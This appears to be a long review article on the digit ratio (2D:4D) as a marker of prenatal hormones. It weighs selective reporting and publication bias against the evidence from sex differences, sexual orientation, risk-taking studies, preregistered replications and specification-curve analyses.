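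The eight inverse-U results for the dictator game look weaker on inspection. In an inverse U, people with mid-range ratios give the most and people at either extreme give less, which the original theory did not predict. Seven of the eight results came from one paper. The eighth came from a study of 602 people that found the curve among its 201 Caucasian participants, but not in the full sample or in the Chinese and South Asian subgroups. Splitting the sample this way gave the researchers three more chances to find a significant result, though there may be a reason for an ethnic difference, since average ratios vary between populations.

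### One significant result among several null ones

Suppose a team tests the right and left ratios against a single outcome, separately in men and women, and only the right ratio in men gives a significant result. In *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and maternal testosterone-to-estradiol ratio measured in early pregnancy*, Richards, Aydin and colleagues argue that the team might emphasise that result and play down the three null ones, although all four tested the same hypothesis and most of the evidence went against it. They call this example conservative because researchers often also test the mean and difference ratios and more than one outcome.

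Some of the research meant to validate the ratio as a hormone marker fits this pattern. An often-cited study of 29 children compared their digit ratios with hormones in the amniotic fluid that surrounded them in the womb, and found the expected link on the right hand but not on the left. An attempt to repeat the study with more children failed. Other researchers studied women with a twin brother, who may have received some of his testosterone before birth. One team found lower ratios in these women on the left hand but not on the right, and another found a significant difference in the mean ratio. Parslow and colleagues note that these two studies had samples of 24 and 28, while studies with samples of 55, 55 and 449 found no significant difference.

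Richards and colleagues describe a concerning pattern across research on the ratio's validity, in which small studies report positive findings and larger ones do not. Selection for significance would produce this pattern, since it exaggerates effects most in small samples. Estimates have similarly shrunk in research on congenital adrenal hyperplasia, where a meta-analysis (an analysis that pools the results of many studies) found effects about half the size of those in a meta-analysis from ten years before. Even after pooling, the effects were significant only for the right hand in males and the left hand in females.

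Richards and colleagues also argue that a free choice of hand and sex makes it hard to detect publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more often than null ones. If a significant result for either hand in either sex is enough to get a paper published, that paper will usually report several null results as well.

This can hide the bias well. Imagine 1,000 studies of a link that doesn't exist, each with four independent tests. Each test has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction, and journals publish a study only if at least one of its tests is. About 96 studies get published and 904 don't. The published studies contain about 385 results, of which 100 are significant in the predicted direction and nearly all the rest are null. Because more than 70% of the published results are null, the literature appears to report null results openly, even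 though journals chose every paper for its positive finding.

If a reviewer gathers just the published results for the right-hand ratio in men, only about a quarter of them will be significant. On average, they will overstate the true effect by about 0.56 standard errors, compared with 2.34 if each study had run only that test and been published only when it was significant. The bias is about a quarter as large, so a statistical check for missing studies is less likely to detect it.

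This limits what anyone can infer from the 133 null results in the economic tallies. They show that many authors published null results, but they don't rule out many unpublished studies in which every test found nothing. It also weakens the evidence from formal checks for publication bias, which have given conflicting results. Parslow and colleagues cite four reviews that raise the possibility of such bias in digit-ratio research and two that found no evidence of it.

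The argument explains why a biased literature might look unbiased, but an unbiased literature would look the same. Critics who use it to dismiss a clean result therefore need other evidence of bias.

A reviewer who pools the data must still choose which studies to include and how to combine them. *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (2022) counts 1,592 specifications for one worked example from digit-ratio research. A critic and a defender could both pool published studies in good faith and reach different answers.

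### How much of the charge anyone has shown

The parts of the critics' case rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers often test several ratios and groups in one study | Documented | Reviews by Putz and colleagues and Parslow and colleagues |
| Significant results often appear in only one hand or one sex | Documented | The same reviews |
| A digit-ratio study can yield a strong correlation by chance alone | Shown to be possible | The poker hands of Smoliga and colleagues |
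| Selective emphasis can hide publication bias | Shown to be possible | The argument of Richards and colleagues and the arithmetic above |
| Selection accounts for most published findings | Suspected | Inference from all of the above |
| Researchers measure by several techniques and withhold some | Suspected | No documented case in any of these works |

In an email quoted by the science journalist Pomeroy (2022), Smoliga wrote, "I suspect that the 2D:4D evangelists are selectively reporting only the positive results". He added that null findings never get published. The first accusation is about what researchers leave out of their papers, and the second is about studies that never become papers.

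The second claim is too sweeping as he put it. The full title of *Radiographic 2D:4D index in females*, an X-ray study, reports that the ratio had no relation to body measurements, behaviour, nutrition, health, occupation or fertility. Another paper is titled *No relationship between the digit ratios (2D:4D) and salivary testosterone change*. By Pomeroy's account, Smoliga grew suspicious partly because the papers he read contained many more null results than significant ones, which he could not have noticed if null results never reached print. These examples are consistent with a weaker version of his claim, that null studies are less likely to be published than positive ones.

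Null results can also go unpublished without anyone deciding to hide them. Student projects, for example, seldom reach a journal, whatever their results. Melissa Hines, a psychologist at Cambridge, once accepted the ratio as a marker of prenatal hormones, but changed her mind after undergraduates could not replicate published studies in their final-year projects.

Levent Neyse, an economist who has worked on several large digit-ratio studies, suspects in *Can economic decisions be predicted by finger lengths?* that the search for results that journals want to publish played an important part in the earlier positive findings. He considers this clearly less unethical than inventing data or hiding part of it, because researchers are free to choose their methods as long as these are sound and transparent. On his account, a literature can fill with false positives without anyone behaving dishonestly.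 This forking-paths explanation requires much less misconduct than Smoliga's email implies.

None of these critics has shown that any digit-ratio researcher measured the same hands by several techniques and withheld the ones that failed. The only studies known to have used more than one technique are those whose authors disclosed it. Richards and colleagues reported that they had set aside their unreliable direct measurements and analysed only the scans, partly because testing both sets would have increased the risk of a false positive. The published analysis would have looked the same if they had not mentioned the direct measurements.

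Readers therefore cannot tell from a finished paper whether its authors tried other techniques. An investigator would have to compare the paper with earlier records, such as laboratory files, student theses or ethics applications, and look for measurements that the paper omits. None of the critics reports having done this.

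## The view that the digit ratio carries a real signal

Defenders of the digit ratio can accept that researchers have tried too many combinations of hand, sex and outcome and still argue that the ratio reflects something biological. Their best evidence is that the ratio differs between men and women. Across 116 samples in which trained people measured the fingers, Hönekopp and Watson found that women's average ratio was about 0.46 standard deviations higher than men's on the right hand and 0.38 higher on the left.

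### A difference that selection alone could hardly produce

Those samples averaged about 216 people. If men and women did not differ, roughly one sample in forty would show a significantly lower ratio in men by chance. Getting 116 such results would take about 4,640 samples and a million participants, and the published differences would still average only about 0.32 standard deviations. Selection may have enlarged the estimate, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

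The sex difference also appears in studies designed for other purposes. *Genome-wide association study identifies nine novel loci for 2D:4D finger ratio* searched for genes that influence the ratio in six groups totalling more than 15,000 people. Women had a higher average ratio than men in all six, on X-rays as well as photocopies. Manning and Fink note that the difference also appeared in the BBC survey, despite errors in how participants measured their own fingers, and was again larger on the right hand.

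Some critics accept that men have lower digit ratios than women but attribute the difference to hand size. Men have longer fingers, and if the index finger does not lengthen in proportion to the ring finger, larger hands will have lower ratios regardless of hormones. Lolli (2017) replaced the ratio with regression models that allow for this and found that the difference reversed, with men having longer index fingers than women relative to their ring fingers.

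*In support of 2D:4D* (Lupu, Monedero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finger length explains the sex difference in digit ratio, using hand scans of 935 men and 900 women, mostly Spanish students. The right-hand ratios of the two sexes differed by 0.0136. A line relating the ratio to finger length, fitted to both sexes together, predicts a difference of 0.0063 from size alone. That probably overstates the effect of size, because the line also absorbs any effect of sex. Lines fitted to men and women separately predict a difference of only 0.0011.

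Their averages and correlations also suggest how the reversal arises. For people with a right ring finger of 7.4 cm, regression predicts an index finger of 7.18 cm in men and 7.16 cm in women, which is the reversed difference. For people with an index finger of 7.2 cm, it predicts a ring finger of 7.53 cm in men and 7.32 cm in women, which is the usual difference. A ring finger of 7.4 cm is short for a man and long for a woman, and in both cases the index finger tends to be less unusual for that sex. The direction of the difference therefore depends on which finger the analyst holds constant. When Lupu and colleagues used a method that treats both fingers as equally noisy, the difference kept its usual direction.

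The defenders have the stronger case on this point, although the difference between the sexes shrinks or disappears in some measurements taken along the back of the hand. The difference is also modest, since a randomly chosen woman has a higher right-hand ratio than a randomly chosen man only about 62% of the time. Lupu and colleagues concede that the ratio is a poor guide to any individual's exposure to hormones.

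### From a sex difference to a hormone marker

A trait can differ between the sexes without measuring prenatal testosterone. In the same Spanish sample, right ring finger length differed by 1.7 standard deviations, four times as much as the ratio did, but nobody proposes finger length as a hormone marker.

The neuroscientist Marc Breedlove, one of the ratio's most prominent defenders, relies mainly on evidence from people with unusual hormonal development. People with complete androgen insensitivity have male chromosomes, but their bodies cannot respond to testosterone. Berenbaum, Bryk and colleagues, in *Fingers as a marker of prenatal androgen exposure*, found that people with this condition had higher ratios than typical men and about the same as typical women. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia should lower the ratio. Richards, Browne and colleagues, in *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and Congenital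 Adrenal Hyperplasia (CAH)*, pooled studies covering 251 girls and women and 108 boys and men with the condition and confirmed that it does. Breedlove considers the matter settled and knows of no better marker that researchers can easily measure in adults.

The same evidence also poses a problem for him. If androgens caused most of the variation between people, those who cannot respond to androgens should have nearly identical ratios, but Richards and colleagues point out that ratios in this group seem to vary about as much as everyone else's. Prenatal hormones could thus shift a whole group's average while other influences, such as genes, produce most of the differences within it. Animal experiments have not resolved the question, since two teams that altered hormones in pregnant mice reported opposite effects on the pups' digits. *Digit ratio, a proposed marker of the prenatal hormone environment*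 (Barrett, Thurston and colleagues, 2020) found no association between the ratio and prenatal sex hormones in preschool children.

McCormick and Carré (2020), in *Facing off with the phalangeal phenomenon and editorial policies*, replied to a review by Breedlove's group. They were willing to assume that prenatal testosterone is weakly linked to the ratio and that many of the reported links with behaviour are valid, but argued that the behavioural links might come from variation in the ratio that is unrelated to testosterone. If the ratio correlates at −0.3 with prenatal testosterone and at −0.12 with risk taking, the correlation between testosterone and risk taking could be anywhere from −0.91 to 0.98. A study that measures only fingers and behaviour therefore provides almost no information about prenatal hormones, even without selective reporting.

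Breedlove's group confined its case to the sex difference and sexual orientation. McCormick and Carré trace much of the scepticism to papers that go far beyond that, linking the ratio to paranormal belief, military service and the grades of dentistry students.

### Reasons for preferring one hand

Defenders argue that the choice among ratios is not arbitrary, and that researchers have a reason to prefer the right hand because it shows a larger sex difference. This preference protects against selective reporting only if researchers held it before they saw their results.

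Manning, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of sex, nation, ethnicity, age and self-reported pubertal development*, trace the preference for the right hand to the 1998 study at the fertility clinic. The links with sperm production were strongest for the right ratio, which led Manning's group to suggest that the right hand is more sensitive to prenatal hormones. The preference was therefore an interpretation of the 1998 data, but it could serve as a prediction for later studies, and Hönekopp and Watson's pooled estimate supports it for the sex difference. The right hand's advantage is small, though. Five of the six groups in the genetic study had measurements of both hands. The sex difference was clearly larger on the right in only one of them, and in another it was twice as large on the left.

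Pooled studies give little sign that the right hand's ratio predicts behaviour better than the left's, even though the sex difference is larger on the right. *A meta-analysis on 2D:4D and athletic prowess* (2010) found no overall advantage for either hand and recommended always studying both. Hönekopp and Watson (2011) found a correlation between digit ratio and aggression of about −0.06 in men and none in women, again with no difference between the hands. *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and sex-role orientation* pooled 28 studies, 46% of them unpublished, and found a link with femininity only for men's left hands, where it accounted for 0.14% of the variation.

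The theory behind the difference ratio, right minus left, builds on a 1990 suggestion by the growth specialist James Tanner that traits that differ between the sexes tend to take a more male form on the right side of the body and a more female form on the left. If testosterone lowers the right ratio more than the left, a low difference ratio should indicate high exposure. Manning's group proposed this in 2000 in connection with hand preference. *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and handedness*, a later meta-analysis, found lower difference ratios in left-handers, as the group had predicted, but the effects were extremely small.

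Manning and colleagues tested the theory again in 2022 on 201,865 adults from the BBC survey. Men had a lower difference ratio than women by 0.065 standard deviations, and theirs was lower in 33 of 41 countries. But in 2008 Manning and Fink had already reported a difference of 0.07 from the same survey, so the overall result was expected. Richards and colleagues tested the theory more fairly in a preregistered meta-analysis. They predicted that people with congenital adrenal hyperplasia would have lower right, left and difference ratios. The right and left ratios were lower, but the difference ratio was not.

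Manning and colleagues suggest that failures to replicate may partly reflect measurement error, since the difference ratio combines the errors in four finger lengths. That is true, but it also gives defenders a ready explanation for any null result. The argument would be more convincing if defenders used it to set a minimum standard of measurement before a study began.

### Sexual orientation

The hormonal theory predicts lower, more male-typical ratios in lesbians than in heterosexual women, and higher ratios in gay men than in heterosexual men. *Sexual orientation and the second to fourth finger length ratio* (Grimbos and colleagues, 2010) pooled the studies and found the expected difference in women but none in men. McCormick and Carré objected that the women's result no longer held after correction for publication bias, which cut the difference from 0.29 to 0.13 standard deviations on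 the right hand and from 0.23 to 0.07 on the left.

Swift-Gallant, Aung and colleagues (2025), including Breedlove, answered with a much larger meta-analysis, *Sexual orientation is associated with 2D:4D finger length ratios in both sexes*. They asked 296 researchers for unpublished data and for the sexual orientation of participants in studies that had not reported it. The meta-analysis covered 51 studies and 227,648 people. More than 200,000 of these people came from the BBC survey, which they left out of the main analysis so that it would not dominate the results.

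The table gives the differences from heterosexual people of the same sex, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are in the direction the theory predicts.

| Group | Right hand | Right, adjusted | Left hand | Left, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusively homosexual women | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| All non-heterosexual women | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Exclusively homosexual men | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
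| All non-heterosexual men | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All eight unadjusted differences have the predicted sign, and all are significant except the one for the right hand in exclusively homosexual men (p = 0.051). This consistency is better evidence than isolated findings would be, although the eight comparisons share many participants.

The adjusted figures come from trim-and-fill, which assumes that the results of unbiased studies would scatter evenly around their average and adds imaginary studies where one side looks sparse. For the right hands of non-heterosexual men, it added seven studies, removed one, and raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.17. Removing any single study never raised the estimate above 0.11, so the imaginary studies must have supplied most of the increase. If researchers had been hiding null results, the gap would have been on the other side, so the adjustment is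 not evidence that few null results went unpublished.

Comparing published with unpublished data is more direct. For the same men, the difference was 0.13 in 33 published datasets and −0.02 in 10 unpublished ones. On the left hand, exclusively homosexual men differed from heterosexual men only in published studies. Swift-Gallant and colleagues acknowledge that positive findings in men were more likely to be published. They may have conceded too much, because they report publication status as a significant influence based on the sum of the squared z-values for the two sets of studies. That statistic tests whether either set shows an effect, not whether the two sets differ. The gap between 0.13 and −0.02 is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

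For women, the analysis found no evidence of publication bias, and the unpublished effects were at least as large as the published ones. This is the defenders' best answer to the charge that null results go unpublished. But it rests on five unpublished datasets, only two of which compared exclusively homosexual with heterosexual women on the right hand. The effect of 0.27 for non-heterosexual women's left hands also fell to a non-significant 0.06 after adjustment.

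The result also seemed to depend on the method of measurement. For non-heterosexual men's right hands, the difference was 0.17 in the 28 datasets from photocopies or scans and −0.06 in the six from direct measurement, though that contrast was not significant. Swift-Gallant and colleagues suggest that future researchers use photocopies or scans, partly because several people can measure an image without knowing whose hand it is, which is a good reason whatever the results. But Manning has recommended direct measurement, which he suggested gives clearer results, according to *2D:4D Suggests a Role of Prenatal Testosterone in Gender Dysphoria*, so a researcher could cite a leading defender of the digit ratio for either method.

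Individual studies also disagree about which sex shows the link between digit ratio and sexual orientation. Breedlove's early work found it only in women, and the BBC survey at first found it only in men. Manning, Fink and Trivers (2023) reanalysed the BBC data with a new measure of orientation in *Digit Ratio (2D:4D; Right-Left 2D:4D) and Multiple Phenotypes*. According to Swift-Gallant and colleagues, this measure, a scale of sexual attraction, showed links in both sexes. A scale may well be better than categories, but switching to it after the categories had shown nothing in women is a clear example of forking paths.

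Lupu and colleagues found a link between digit ratio and sexual orientation in men but not in women, and no link between the ratio and handedness in either sex. They reported the null results openly, and they reused hands from earlier publications so that they could not pick participants to suit the result, though this did not restrict their choice of analysis. They measured orientation by category, on a continuous scale and by a combination of the two, with cut-offs they set after examining people who had given both kinds of answer. Their estimate for gay men also looks too large. The 32 men who chose that category had an average right-hand ratio of 0.982, against 0.960 for heterosexual men and 0.975 for women. It would be surprising if a shift in prenatal hormones gave these men more female-typical fingers than the average woman.

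### Lottery choices and stated attitudes to risk

Brañas-Garza, Galizzi and Nieboer (2018), in *Experimental and Self-Reported Measures of Risk Taking and Digit Ratio (2D:4D)*, come closest to what the critics ask for. They scanned both hands of 704 people at the London School of Economics, and two assistants who never met each measured the fingers. Participants chose among six lotteries, from a guaranteed £28 to an even chance of £2 or £70, knowing they might be paid for their choice. They also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

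| Measure of risk taking | Right ratio | Left ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | −0.126 (p = 0.001) | −0.108 (p = 0.005) |
| Self-rated willingness | −0.010 (p = 0.79) | −0.021 (p = 0.58) |

People with lower digit ratios chose riskier lotteries, and both correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests. Merging the two riskiest lotteries, as a reviewer had suggested, did not materially change the results. The ratio accounts for less than 2% of the variation in choices.

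The result for self-rated risk is harder to fit into the theory. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that a gamble for real money may engage hormonal influences that a general question does not. They had chosen to compare paid and unpaid measures, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. They could have explained the reverse pattern by saying that a general question captures a stable disposition better than a single bet. Their sessions also included personality questions and several other paid decisions, so the data allowed many more tests than these four.

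When the sample was split by sex, the lottery link was significant only for the left hand in men and only for the right hand in women. Critics are suspicious of this kind of mixed pattern, but selective reporting cannot explain this one, because the paper prints all four correlations. A weak real effect would produce much the same pattern. If the true correlation were −0.12 in all four cases, a test on this many men would reach significance only about two times in five, and a test on this many women about seven times in ten.

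Brañas-Garza and colleagues nevertheless accept that selective reporting of hands and sexes may have affected earlier work. They cite Apicella and colleagues, who observed that studies reporting fewer versions of the digit ratio have a higher proportion of significant results. Their own list of ten earlier experiments on risk is consistent with this, though ten studies are too few to settle the question. Four of the seven experiments that reported a single ratio found a link, compared with one of the three that reported both hands.

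## What digit-ratio studies found once the choice was fixed or every choice was reported

Earlier digit-ratio findings disappeared in most studies where researchers fixed the hand, sex and outcome in advance or reported every choice they could have made. This is what we would expect if the earlier findings came from selecting among those options. But poor measurement may have produced some of the null results, and a large American survey found a weak link between digit ratio and risk taking.

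### Four studies of one German panel

In late 2018, 263 interviewers used digital calipers to measure the fingers of about 3,500 adults in the Innovation Sample of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Four studies have used these measurements. *2D:4D does not predict economic preferences* (Neyse, Johannesson and Dreber, 2021) covers risk taking, altruism, trust, and the willingness to return favours or punish unfairness. *2D:4D and Self-Employment Using Soep Data* (Fossen, Neyse and colleagues, 2020) covers self-employment. *Depression, neuroticism and 2D:4D ratio* (Lautenbacher and Neyse, 2020) covers depression and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). *Cognitive reflection and 2D:4D* (Neyse, Fossen and colleagues, 2023) covers the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer.

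| Outcome | People | What the researchers fixed in advance | Link with the digit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five economic preferences | about 3,450 | Measurement procedure and tests, before the interviewers began | None significant |
| Self-employment | about 2,600 | All main analyses, before anyone linked the finger and job data | None significant; three robustness checks below 0.05 |
| Depression and neuroticism | up to 3,389 | No plan of their own; a related study's plan guided the models | None significant; some neuroticism results below 0.05 |
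| Cognitive reflection | about 2,500 | 72 models, before access to the test answers | Nothing below 0.05 |

In the last three studies, "significant" means a p-value below 0.005. The researchers treated values between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive. This stricter threshold makes null results more likely, so comparisons with older studies should also consider results with p-values below 0.05.

The panel measured preferences with questionnaires. SOEP's *Prenatal Testosterone Exposure (2D:4D) and Economic Preferences* describes the questions, one of which asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they were to punish unfair treatment even if doing so left them worse off. The null result for risk agrees with what Brañas-Garza and colleagues found when they asked people to rate themselves, but it doesn't test the link they found with paid lottery choices.

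Fossen and colleagues set out to repeat a British study of 974 adults. That study had linked lower left-hand ratios to self-employment in men and, less clearly, in women, but had found no link for the right hand. Fossen and colleagues already had the finger measurements when they registered their plan, but nobody had joined the measurements to the job data, so they could not have known the result. The panel's staff can confirm that the plan was registered before the data were joined.

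In the British data, a difference of one standard deviation in the left ratio was associated with a change of 5.8 percentage points in self-employment among men and 3.3 among women. In the German data, the changes were 1.0 and 0.2 points. With both sexes pooled, the 99.5% confidence intervals excluded changes larger than about 2 points. Only 7.4% of the sample was self-employed, so even a change of 2 points could matter. Fossen and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out smaller effects would require larger studies. The published version, *2D:4D and Self-Employment* (2022), uses a smaller sample of more than 2,100 adults and also reports no significant association.

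Tests of cognitive reflection use questions whose obvious answer is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. An earlier study of 623 students had linked lower digit ratios on both hands to better scores. The researchers who ran it reviewed the plan for the German replication and confirmed that it followed their analysis, so a change of method is a less likely explanation for the null result. For the left and mean ratios, the replication's main estimates ran opposite to the earlier finding. None of its 72 models gave a positive finding that a researcher could have selected for publication, though many of the models were close variants of one another.

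Neyse and colleagues also calculated how much their result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the original finding had a 50% chance of being true. A replication with 80% power misses a true effect 20% of the time. If there is no effect, it correctly finds nothing 99.5% of the time at the 0.005 threshold. After a null result, the chance that the original finding is true is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 0.17

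A reader who began 90% confident would still be 64% confident. This calculation applies to effects of at least about 0.07 standard deviations, because the study had less power to detect smaller ones.

The mental-health results are less clear. Lautenbacher and Neyse tested the right, left and mean ratios against a past diagnosis of depression, neuroticism and current depressive symptoms. In all nine estimates, higher ratios went with more depression or neuroticism, as predicted, but only the link between the mean ratio and neuroticism had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03). That p-value rose above 0.05 when they controlled for age or grouped participants by interviewer, and they suggested that the link might be spurious. However, their published correlations imply that controlling for age would lower the estimate by only about 0.005, from roughly 0.04. A change that small can move a p-value above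 0.05, but it doesn't show that age explains the link. In any case, the mean ratio accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in neuroticism.

When they added a squared term, the right-hand digit ratio had p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.048 for the three outcomes. Another team, using the usual 0.05 threshold and reporting only these results, could have published a paper on a curved relationship between finger length and mental health. Neyse later summarised the study as finding no significant relationship with depression or neuroticism. That summary is correct at the 0.005 threshold, but it omits the suggestive results.

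### How well the interviewers measured fingers

Null results are weak evidence if the measurements are poor, and there are signs that these were. In Lautenbacher and Neyse's data, the right and left ratios correlated at only 0.34, compared with about 0.6 to 0.75 in several other studies. Women's ratios exceeded men's by 0.08 standard deviations on the right hand and 0.14 on the left, while Hönekopp and Watson's pooled estimates were 0.46 and 0.38. In the self-employment data, the left ratio ranged from 0.37 to 2.27, and values that extreme are implausible for uninjured hands.

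The interviewers had instructions to remeasure any ratio well outside the range 0.8 to 1.1. The researchers also repeated their analyses with the second measurements, and again without extreme values. These checks deal with large errors, but not with the ordinary imprecision that weakens the correlation between hands.

If careful measurement would have given a correlation of 0.7 between hands, and the errors on the two hands were independent, the panel's ratios had about half the usual reliability, which would shrink their correlations with any trait by about 30%. A correlation of 0.10 would shrink to 0.07, and a study of 3,400 people would still have about a 90% chance of reaching p < 0.005. If the correlation were 0.05 before shrinking, that chance would be only about 20%. The panel is therefore good evidence against moderate links but not against very small ones, for which it is weak evidence.

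Even this may be too generous, because something other than random error must have narrowed the average gap between men and women. The gap was only 0.004 on the right hand, compared with 0.010 in the BBC survey, and random error spreads the ratios out without changing the average gap. Before the 263 interviewers took measurements in people's homes, two assistants tested the measurement guidelines and got results indistinguishable from a scanner's, but that is weak evidence of how well the interviewers measured.

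*Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* (van Leeuwen, Smeets and colleagues, 2020) used a different sample and gives some independent support for the null results. The study followed people from birth and compared their economic preferences with their digit ratios and with testosterone at birth. It had a 90% chance of detecting a digit-ratio effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a stated limit, indicated that most effects were unlikely to be larger than that.

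### Eighteen regressions on 330 women

Parslow and colleagues followed their tally of earlier tests with an experiment on 330 women in a Swedish trial of the contraceptive pill. Two people measured each woman's fingers with calipers, and the right-hand and left-hand ratios correlated at 0.63, much more strongly than in the German panel. The women divided money between themselves and a charity five times, and made 18 choices between a sure payment and a gamble. They also added numbers for pay, then chose whether to be paid for each correct answer or to compete in a tournament.

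The team tested three outcomes (giving, risk taking and willingness to compete) against three digit ratios (right hand, left hand and their mean), with and without a squared term, and reported all 18 regressions. Sixteen showed no significant link, even at the 0.05 threshold. The other two linked willingness to compete to the left ratio and to the mean ratio, both with a squared term and both with p < 0.005.

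Those two results describe an inverse U. Based on the printed coefficients, the peak is at a ratio of about 0.987, and roughly 70% of the women had ratios below that. So for most of the women, a higher ratio went with more willingness to compete, the opposite of what the hormonal theory predicts. No earlier study had reported such a curve for competitiveness, and Parslow and colleagues concluded that it was probably a false positive.

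A correction for multiple tests would not have led to that conclusion by itself. The coefficient and standard error for the left ratio imply a p-value of about 0.002, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028 for 18 tests. The result was also fragile in that both p-values rose above 0.005 when the team controlled for how well the women added numbers. But the main reasons for doubting the curve are its direction and the lack of any earlier report of it, and both require judgement. A team that wanted a finding could have pointed out that others had reported an inverse U for giving.

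A precise plan would have reduced the need for this judgement. In the trial's plan, posted in August 2015 before data collection ended, the team said only that it would test digit-ratio results that others had reported as significant. Parslow and colleagues acknowledge that they should have specified the exact tests. Taken literally, the plan did not cover the two significant regressions, because nobody had reported those relationships before. It also left the team free to use a charity as the recipient of the money, although in the earlier studies the money went to another participant.

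The experiment could not settle whether weak correlations exist. At the 0.05 threshold, it had a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17 but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.07. A correlation of 0.07 would be enough to explain the lopsided tally of earlier results on risk.

### A weak link with risk taking

In *Born to be wild*, Finley, Kalwij and Kapteyn (2022) used a cruder measure on many more people. They asked 5,898 adults in a representative American internet panel whether the index finger on each hand was shorter than, longer than, or the same length as the ring finger. Participants also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. About 70% answered the questions twice, roughly seven months apart. A third of those who first said their left index finger was shorter gave a different answer the second time.

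Finley and colleagues used the repeated answers to correct for the weakening effect of such errors. Their model assumes that each hand has a fixed true ratio, which a person perceives with some random error. The person answers "shorter", "the same" or "longer" depending on where the perceived ratio falls. The model uses these answers to calculate the expected true ratio. Someone who reports a longer index finger on both hands, both times, gets a high expected ratio, while someone whose answers conflict gets one nearer the average.

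They then fitted a regression of this form:

risk taking = constant + b × (expected left ratio + expected right ratio) + controls

With the ratios measured in standard deviations, b was −0.055 (standard error 0.017). People whose ratios were one standard deviation higher on both hands therefore rated their willingness to take risks 0.11 points lower. That is about a fifth of the gap between men and women but only 0.05 standard deviations of the ratings, so knowing someone's digit ratio would hardly help to predict their answer.

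The result holds without the correction for error. In the uncorrected answers, people with a longer index finger relative to their ring finger reported less willingness to take risks, and the test of any link with the ratio gave p = 0.004. Correcting for error changes the estimated size of the link more than the evidence for it. Adding controls for race, mother's education, schooling and health did not weaken the link.

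Finley and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they could choose the model and the controls after seeing the data. They had less choice of outcome, because the survey module paired the finger questions with a single question about risk. The corrected estimates were also similar for both hands and both sexes, which is reassuring.

Their uncorrected results by hand and sex look much more like the older literature. The link was significant for men's right hands and women's left hands, but not for men's left hands or women's right hands. The link did not differ significantly between hands or between sexes. A single weak link could explain the mixed pattern, as with the lottery choices that Brañas-Garza and colleagues studied.

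This finding is compatible with the German null result for risk, because the German panel had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold. A preregistered survey with repeated, careful measurement of several thousand people would be a fairer test than either study.

### Pooling one literature in 1,592 ways

Preregistration works best for new data, but researchers can apply specification-curve analysis to a literature that already exists. Martin Voracek, Michael Kossmeier and Ulrich Tran used it in *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* to examine a claimed link between the digit ratio and the gene for the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts on cells.

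The androgen receptor gene contains a short sequence, CAG, that repeats a different number of times in different people. Receptors with fewer repeats respond more strongly to testosterone. If testosterone lowers the digit ratio, people with more repeats should have higher ratios. In 2003, Manning's group reported this pattern in 50 men, with correlations of 0.29 for the right-hand ratio and 0.36 for the difference ratio, but only 0.005 for the left-hand ratio. Breedlove later called the link the strongest evidence that androgens affect the ratio. Two meta-analyses have since found no link, but researchers kept citing the 2003 study, usually as if it were unchallenged.

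Voracek and colleagues gathered 31 samples with 10,183 people and first varied which samples to include. They listed six features of the 2003 study that a reviewer might require: male, adult, healthy and white participants, direct measurement, and full publication of the results. For each feature, a reviewer could include only the samples that have it, only those that lack it, or both, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. After removing the many combinations that contained fewer than two samples or duplicated another, they had 85 distinct subsets for the right-hand ratio, 62 for the left-hand ratio and 52 for the difference between the hands.

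They then analysed each subset in eight ways. They used the correlations either as published or after a standard transformation that makes their errors closer to normal, and combined them with one of four models. One model assumes that the true correlation is the same in every sample, two allow it to vary, and the fourth gives every sample equal weight whatever its size. Analysing all 199 subsets (85 + 62 + 52) in eight ways gave 1,592 analyses.

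| Ratio | Subsets | Specifications | Significant positive results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85 | 680 | 56 | 8.2% |
| Left | 62 | 496 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Right minus left | 52 | 416 | 4 | 1.0% (printed as 2.7%) |

At least one of the figures in the last row is wrong in the original, because 4 out of 416 is about 1% and no whole number out of 416 rounds to 2.7%. Either share would be too small to change the conclusion.

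The 8.2% for the right ratio is higher than the 2.5% of significant positive results expected from independent tests of a nonexistent link. Chance could still produce the higher figure, because these specifications reuse the same samples, and one sample with a positive correlation that arose by chance can make dozens of them significant together. The team therefore simulated 1,000 literatures in which the true correlation was always zero, keeping the 31 samples and their features but replacing every correlation with random noise of the appropriate size. They reran all the specifications on each simulated literature, sorted the results from smallest to largest, and recorded the range containing the middle 95% of simulated values at each position. The real results stayed inside that range at every position for all three ratios.

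The significant results mostly came from small subsets, often in the analyses that weighted every sample equally. There, a sample of 15 Slovak boys with a correlation of 0.61 counts as much as a sample of 2,718 British girls with a correlation of 0.05. Few statisticians would defend equal weighting, but Voracek and colleagues included it because it resembles how people read a literature when they count studies and ignore their size.

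The method removes the reviewer's freedom to choose among the listed analyses, but someone still has to choose which analyses to list. Voracek and colleagues did not preregister their list because they meant the example to illustrate a method, but they recommend that others preregister theirs. As a check, they also pooled 100,000 random subsets from the more than two billion possible for the right ratio, and the results clustered around zero.

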